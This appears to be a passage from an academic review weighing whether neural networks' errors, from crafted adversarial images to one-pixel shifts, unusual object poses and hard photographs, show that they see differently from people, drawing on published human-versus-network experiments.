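That advice explains why nearly all the evidence comes from altered pictures, since people make too few errors on ordinary ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann included ordinary ImageNet photographs, with answers from two people. Newer networks' errors matched people's no better than AlexNet's did, and the more accurate networks were slightly less consistent with people. But people and networks were all about 96% accurate. With only four errors each in 100 pictures, one more shared error raises κ by about 0.26.

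If one observer makes no errors, κ is zero however often the other one fails. This makes the measure useless for one-pixel shifts if, as seems likely, such shifts almost never cause people to make errors. It would give the same value to a network that fails on 1% of the shifted pictures and one that fails on 30%.

Harder photographs offer a better comparison. Two people labelled the cropped photographs of ImageNet-A-Plus. One was right on 79.5% of them and the other on 76.7%, and at least one of the two was right on 92%. These results imply an error consistency of only about 0.2 between them. Two people are too few for a general estimate, but a network's errors could have been quite different from either person's and still have matched them as closely as the two people's errors matched each other.

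In the viewing-time experiment by Mayo and colleagues, which also used photographs altered only by cropping, the pictures that people took longer to recognise were also harder for networks. This suggests some shared difficulty.

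## Whether these failures are stronger evidence than crafted attacks

A failure supports the unlike-perception thesis only if it is likelier under that thesis than under the main rival explanation, which is that networks see in much the same way as people but are worse built or worse trained. Write U for the thesis, W for the rival and F for the failure. Then:

odds of U against W, given F = odds before F × P(F | U) / P(F | W)

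The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the failure hardly changes the odds, however bizarre it looks.

Searching for failures pushes the ratio towards 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a random small change fools a network 20% of the time if U is true and 5% of the time if W is true. An error after a single change then has a ratio of 4. An experimenter who tries 100 independent changes will find at least one error more than 99% of the time in either case, so finding one is almost no evidence for U over W. The number of tries needed and the kind of error could still be informative.

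Nobody appears to have compared crafted attacks with failures that nobody crafted to see which are stronger evidence. Firestone lists the two side by side but does not rank them. His examples include an altered orange that a network labels "power drill" and an overturned school bus that it labels "snowplow". Dujmović and colleagues come closest, in a short passage about errors caused by pose and colour. Most of the relevant arguments were made for other purposes.

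### No one can run the search on a brain

An attacker needs the network's weights to follow the gradient. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) that nobody has this kind of access to a brain. People usually resist images made to fool networks, but an equally thorough search for images that fool people might succeed.

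Attacks often fail to carry over between networks too, and nobody concludes from this that the networks work in fundamentally different ways. Dujmović and colleagues think that attacks do count against networks as models of human vision, but they accept that this limits the argument.

The usual way of choosing attacks also favours people, because their success is partly a condition of the test. Researchers normally keep the alteration small enough that a person would still give the original label, since a larger one might change what the picture shows. Elsayed and colleagues insist that an attack is an input designed to cause a mistake, whether or not people would make it too. If the definition required people to disagree with the network, an input that led both to the same mistake would not count as an attack.

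Limits on eyesight provide another explanation for attacks like the panda. Zhou and Firestone note that people may miss such alterations because of limits on their acuity and sensitivity to contrast, which have little to do with how they recognise objects. Some alterations are too small to change any pixel on an ordinary screen, so the person sees the original picture while the network receives the altered one.

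### Attacks on people who see a picture briefly

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether attacks designed for networks can also influence people. They used ImageNet photographs from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. They altered each photograph until ten convolutional networks all labelled it as the other category in its pair. To make the networks' input more like a person's, they put a layer in front of each network that blurred the picture more towards the edges, as the eye does.

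The attack could change a pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, twice the limit of 16 common in research on pixel attacks. People could see the change, but with unlimited time they generally still recognised the original object.

In the experiment, 38 people saw pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a mask of ten random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons. Some pictures were unaltered, some carried the attack, and some carried the same alteration turned upside down, which kept its strength and texture but no longer lined up with the photograph. The upside-down version was a control, since any added pattern might make a briefly shown picture harder to recognise.

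Elsayed and colleagues report how many people were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the others:

| Pictures | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the alteration upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the attack had no effect, about half of the people in each group would do worse. The values in the last column are only moderately above half, but when the researchers averaged over all trials, the difference was clear for two of the groups and borderline for spiders and snakes.

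A further test removed the correct answer from the choices. People saw, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups they chose the attack's target more often than chance. A general loss of picture quality could not produce this result, because it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

The attack affected people much less than it affected networks. According to Dujmović and colleagues, human accuracy fell by less than 10%. A ResNet-50 that was not used to design the attack labelled 93% of the cats and dogs correctly when the alteration was upside down, but only 8.7% with the attack itself. The experiment therefore shows that people and networks are both somewhat sensitive to the same features, but not that they are equally vulnerable.

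Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with unlimited time may resist the attack because feedback connections in the brain make them more robust, or that people may be just as vulnerable to attacks that nobody knows how to construct. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Some of the alterations may also have added real features of the target class. The researchers show an altered cat that looks somewhat like a dog even on a long look, though they chose it to illustrate the effect and say it is not typical. To the extent that an attack adds dog features to an image, answering "dog" is closer to a mistake a person might make.

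### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone used attacks that other researchers had made without any model of the eye. In most of their eight experiments, they told people that a machine had labelled the pictures and asked them to guess the labels. The first seven experiments each recruited 200 people online, and the last recruited 400.

The first four experiments used 48 fooling images, such as a round golden blob that the network AlexNet labelled "bagel". The other experiments used coloured static, handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading surface textures.

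Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed the data and calculated the share of pictures on which the average person agreed with it:

| Pictures | Choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
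| Fooling images | 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | Eight pictures for each label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

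The two percentages differ widely when there are many labels. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person guessing at random will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. The reported 88% and 90% are well above this, but none of the 335 people in those two experiments matched the machine on half of the pictures.

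The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* raises a related problem with the first experiment. It counts a person as above chance only if their result is statistically distinguishable from guessing, which lowers the share of people above chance from 98% to 81.2%. The post also argues that working out why a machine made a mistake is different from making the mistake oneself. The "What is this?" experiment partly answers that objection, since people who simply labelled the pictures agreed with the machine about as often as people who tried to guess its answer.

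#### When the wrong labels are also plausible

The agreement could come from crude cues. People asked whether an orange blob is a bagel or a school of fish might choose the bagel because the blob's colour fits it better. Zhou and Firestone had tried to rule this out by asking people to choose between the network's first and second choices. Dujmović and colleagues replied that the network often gave its first choice a score above 99%, so its second choice was not necessarily the alternative a person would find most tempting.

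They ran five experiments of their own. In the first, they picked three rival labels for each of ten fooling images, choosing labels that shared some visible feature with the image. For example, the network labelled an image containing a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and the rivals were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, against 25% by chance. Another group, who saw rival labels drawn at random, chose it 49.8% of the time.

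The second experiment used different images, made by the same method for the same ten categories. People agreed with the network far more often than chance on the images that an earlier group had judged most like their category, and less often than chance on those judged least like it. The network was equally confident about both sets.

When people chose from ten labels, they agreed with the network about 26% of the time on images made to fool networks trained on ImageNet, but hardly more than the 10% expected by chance on images made to fool networks trained on handwritten digits. Dujmović and colleagues also generated new static-like images with a standard gradient method, and people agreed with the network on these no more often than chance, either overall or on any single image.

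A final experiment used 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. If people and networks rely on the same features, people should agree with the networks' label more often on images that fool many networks. People agreed with it more often than chance when the rival labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the rivals were tempting.

These experiments refute the idea that people generally see such images as the objects the network labels them as. They are weaker evidence that human and machine vision differ in kind, because the researchers chose the tempting labels by hand, and different labels would have given a different result. The network's high confidence is also hard to interpret, because "volcano" can score 99% just by fitting better than the other labels. Zhou and Firestone compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear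 to be one. An ordinary classifier's output can't show that distinction.

### What ordinary failures avoid

The most obvious advantage of unconstructed failures is that some of them involve no search. Applying a fixed change measures how often the network errs, and that rate can differ between U and W even when they cannot differ in whether any error exists.

This advantage applies to fixed changes, not to all unconstructed failures. Engstrom and colleagues tried up to 775 rotations and shifts on each picture. Hendrycks and colleagues altered no pictures, but they also searched for errors by filtering. Selecting pictures that a classifier gets wrong can make people look more accurate than the classifier even when they are no more accurate overall. A filtered photograph may therefore be weaker evidence than an attack that succeeded on the first try.

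Another advantage is that researchers can show people the same picture, and people can see what is in it. The limits of the eye do not explain why a network labels a stingray on a beach "volcano". But blur in the eye's optics may partly explain why people still recognize images after one-pixel shifts, just as limited acuity protects them from faint pixel noise.

Showing people the pictures can also reveal that the pictures are hard. The two trained volunteers who labelled ImageNet-A-Plus were wrong on more than a fifth of the photographs, and the experiments on small crops showed that human recognition can be fragile too. Buckner warns against inflated ideas of human competence, a bias he calls "anthropofabulation". His warning applies especially to unconstructed failures, because the pictures look so easy that researchers may not bother to test people on them.

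Failures that nobody crafted also arise in ordinary use, so the objection that crafted attacks are too unnatural to count doesn't apply to them. But aliasing and the narrow range of training photographs can also explain them, so W predicts these failures about as well as U does. If we didn't know about these explanations, a label that changed after a one-pixel shift would be much stronger evidence for the thesis. It was reasonable to find such a change more troubling in 2018 than after researchers had built networks without aliasing.

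The rise in scores on ImageNet-A weakens the evidence further, because W predicts that better training and larger networks will remove such errors. The newer networks might still see differently from people while giving the right labels, but showing this would require evidence other than these errors.

### What attacks control better

Crafted attacks make it easier to identify the cause of an error, because the attacker begins with a picture that the network labels correctly and knows exactly what has changed. ImageNet-A photographs differ from ordinary ones in background, size, lighting and pose all at once, so finding which difference caused an error takes further experiments.

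An attack can also come with a precise control. Elsayed and colleagues turned their alteration upside down, which kept its strength the same. The two test networks then gave the target label on at most 1.5% of the pictures, compared with 57% to 89% for the original alteration. The networks must have responded to how the alteration lined up with the photograph, since the same amount of disturbance in another arrangement rarely produced the target label. A one-pixel shift is just as well controlled, so this argument favours attacks over filtered photographs but not over fixed changes.

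Attacks have also kept working as networks have become more accurate, which makes the errors harder to blame on poor training. One of the two test networks, an Inception-v3, had been trained on attacked pictures as well as ordinary ones, and the attack still succeeded on 74% to 89% of the pictures. In 2026, Chen and colleagues could still craft attacks on Qwen3.5-4B and other vision-language models, although small shifts made those attacks much weaker.

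The persistence of these errors would be stronger evidence for U if a system that saw like a person could be expected to make none. But there are geometric reasons to think that such a system would make some too.

### A common cause for attacks and errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that crafted attacks and errors on randomly degraded pictures both come from the same set of misclassified pictures. Every classifier gets some possible pictures wrong. Testing with random noise measures how much of the space around a given picture these errors fill, and an attack measures how close the nearest one is.

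Consider a picture x that the classifier labels correctly. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If a flat boundary separates the right answers from the errors, the distance from x to the nearest error is:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. For μ = 1%, it is −2.33. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

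With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. This distance does not depend on the number of pixel values, n, but the distance to a typical noisy copy is σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values. So if random noise causes an error only once in 100 tries, a well-aimed change 24 times smaller will also cause one.

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which neural networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues tested it on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each picture, they found the noise level at which 1% of the noisy copies caused an error, then used a gradient search to find the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. When they added noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of the copies as "miniature poodle". The formula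 predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246 from the original photograph, and the search found one at 0.189. A typical noisy copy was 31.4 away.

They also apply a theorem that does not depend on a flat boundary. Among all possible arrangements of errors with a given error rate in noise, the flat one keeps the errors furthest from a typical noisy copy. For any classifier with an error rate μ below one half:

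median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues draw conclusions about networks, but the theorem makes no assumption about how the classifier works. It would also apply to a person, to the extent that a person's answer to each picture can be treated as fixed. If an observer misclassified only one in a million noisy copies of a picture, at least half of the copies would still lie within 4.75σ of an image the observer gets wrong. For a CIFAR-10 picture with σ = 0.1, that distance is about 0.48, less than one-eleventh of the typical distance between a noisy copy and the original.

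If this is right, the existence of nearby errors is weak evidence for the thesis, because a human-like observer who occasionally made mistakes in noise would have them too. Comparing how often people and networks err in noise would be more informative, and researchers can do that without computing gradients.

#### How far the argument reaches

Training experiments partly support a common cause. Ford and colleagues found that training networks on noisy pictures made them more resistant to small attacks, and that training them on attacks made them more accurate on noisy pictures. But on CIFAR-10, training on attacks lowered accuracy on pictures with greatly reduced contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%, and both kinds of training made networks worse on dense fog. One network trained on handwritten digits resisted small attacks without becoming more accurate in noise, which they attribute to a decision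 boundary that is far from flat.

The researchers mention shifts as another weakness of current networks but did not test them. Engstrom and colleagues found that training against pixel attacks gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts, which suggests that those failures do not share the common cause. Networks trained that way did, however, hold up somewhat better than expected between video frames. The argument therefore weakens the contrast between attacks and random noise more than the contrast between attacks and shifted pictures or strange poses.

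Ford and colleagues also found a failure by accident. An Inception-v3 trained on noisy pictures correctly labelled 57% of very noisy ImageNet photographs when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% on the public version of the same test, which stores the noisy pictures as compressed files. It labelled one picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% afterwards. People can hardly see the difference, but the failure may have happened simply because the network had learned to handle one kind of noise and compression had changed it into another.

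### Real patterns, noise and artefacts

An attack might work by exploiting features that do help to identify objects, even though people cannot see them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by altering training pictures with attacks, giving them the wrong labels that the attacks produced, and training a new network only on those pictures. The new network could still label ordinary photographs correctly. The alterations must have contained information about the categories, though critics replied that it might have leaked from the network used to make the attacks.

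On one reading, this helps the thesis, because networks would then use real patterns that people miss. Buckner compares these patterns to the extra colours that some birds can see. But a bird with a fourth type of cone might process colour in much the same way as a person and just see more colours. So a difference in the features that two systems use does not show that they process those features differently.

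Buckner also raises the possibility that some of these patterns are artefacts, by which he means systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as lens flare or the change in pitch of a passing train's horn. An artefact can be useful or misleading, depending on whether people know its source. One of his examples is the chequered texture that early image generators left in their pictures, which engineers traced to the stride of a layer and then largely removed.

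Aliasing fits this description closely, since it also comes from the stride and engineers can remove it. The origin of the patterns behind crafted attacks is less clear. Attacks are therefore harder to dismiss as a side effect of the design, but it is also harder to say how probable they are under W, so they are not necessarily strong evidence.

### Performance, competence and a harder case

Firestone distinguishes what a system knows from what it does on a given occasion, and he derives three rules for comparing people and machines from this distinction. Researchers can give the machine human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did with their model of the eye. They can give people the machine's limits, as Zhou and Firestone did by restricting the labels. Or they can adapt the task to each side, as Funke and colleagues did by letting a network select its own minimal images. In all three cases,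 an apparent difference between people and networks shrank.

He takes the approach from research on infants and animals. Babies look longer at objects that float without support, which shows an understanding of gravity that their clumsiness hides when they drop their toys. The same method can also confirm a difference. Researchers suspected that chimpanzees might fail to speak only because of their vocal tracts, so they taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but never the grammar.

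Firestone's example of a difference that survives such checks uses pictures of simple shapes, which are neither crafted attacks nor ordinary photographs. Other researchers tested whether nine convolutional networks could learn to tell if two shapes in a picture were the same. All nine scored at or near chance, although they easily learned other relations, such as whether two shapes touched. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Sharp eyesight does not help with the task, people and networks choose between the same two answers, and ducklings and bees can do similar tasks.

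Even this failure is specific to particular networks. Firestone notes that a different architecture could solve the task, though by inefficient brute force. His example is still a useful standard because the researchers chose the task to test a specific ability and then ruled out more superficial explanations. Researchers have taken both steps for few of the failures under shifts or on odd photographs. Where they have done so for shifts, a superficial explanation accounted for most of the failure.

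*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) extends the distinction from vision to the question of how to compare language models fairly with people.

### Networks as models of human vision

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) ask how good the evidence is that neural networks resemble human vision. Researchers who call networks the best models of human vision rely mainly on the networks' accuracy and on how well they predict people's errors and brain activity.

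Bowers and colleagues object that prediction can succeed without a shared mechanism. A digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one but works differently. Bowers and colleagues also criticise how researchers calculate the predictions. Brain-Score, a widely used benchmark, averages over changes in size, position and orientation, so it does not show how a network handles each one. It also averages over the 17 kinds of altered picture that Geirhos and colleagues had kept separate to test particular hypotheses.

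They would rather judge models by controlled experiments that change one thing at a time. The best support for a model comes from passing a "severe" test, one the model would probably fail if it were wrong in a relevant way. This is close to requiring a likelihood ratio far from 1. By this standard, a one-pixel shift is a better test than a set of odd photographs, because the experimenter can compare the results before and after a single change. But it mainly tests whether the network samples its input without aliasing, which few people would consider central to human vision.

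Bowers and colleagues conclude that current networks account for almost no findings from psychology and differ profoundly from people. Their criticism of prediction as evidence weakens the case that networks resemble people, but it doesn't show that the differences are profound. That conclusion depends on the discrepancies they cite, and on whether each one comes from the networks' design or only from their training.

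Their critics disagree about this. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept that networks often match human accuracy using different strategies, and report that the mismatch is growing as networks become larger and more accurate. But they expect better data and learning methods to fix it. The growing mismatch is evidence against treating rising scores as a sign that networks are becoming more like humans, though the proposed remedy fits W better than U.

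Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend networks as a general framework for building models in psychology, which researchers can extend when a particular network falls short. On that view, a failure counts against only one of many possible models. Slagter (2023) sides more with Bowers and colleagues. She describes human perception as active and guided from the top down, whereas engineers usually train a network by feeding it pictures. If she is right, people and networks process images differently, but the evidence for this comes from research on people, not from networks' mistakes.

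### Which failures carry more weight

Failures that nobody constructed are not, as a class, stronger evidence than crafted attacks. One-pixel shifts avoid the objection that the failures were found by searching, but they have the best-understood innocent explanation of any failure considered here. Filtered photographs were found by a search, and many of the errors on them disappear with better networks. They remain useful evidence only where people demonstrably avoid the error and neither clutter nor the object's small size can explain it.

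Faint pixel attacks are no better as evidence that a network sees differently from a person. They are likely to exist even for a network that sees much as a person does, because the attacker searches for errors, errors tend to lie close to correctly classified images, and the eye misses faint changes. Visible attacks that fool many networks are more informative, but they partly reveal a weakness that people share, since they also sway people who see the picture briefly.

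Objects in unusual poses are stronger evidence than either, at least against the image classifiers of the time. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment, the five classifiers did much worse than people with unlimited time, even on the rotated objects that EfficientNet-L2 had labelled correctly, a selection that favoured the networks. Neither a search for errors nor poor human eyesight can explain that gap. A lack of unusual poses in the training pictures might explain it. Gemini 1.5 Flash's near-human score shows that a neural network can nearly close the gap.
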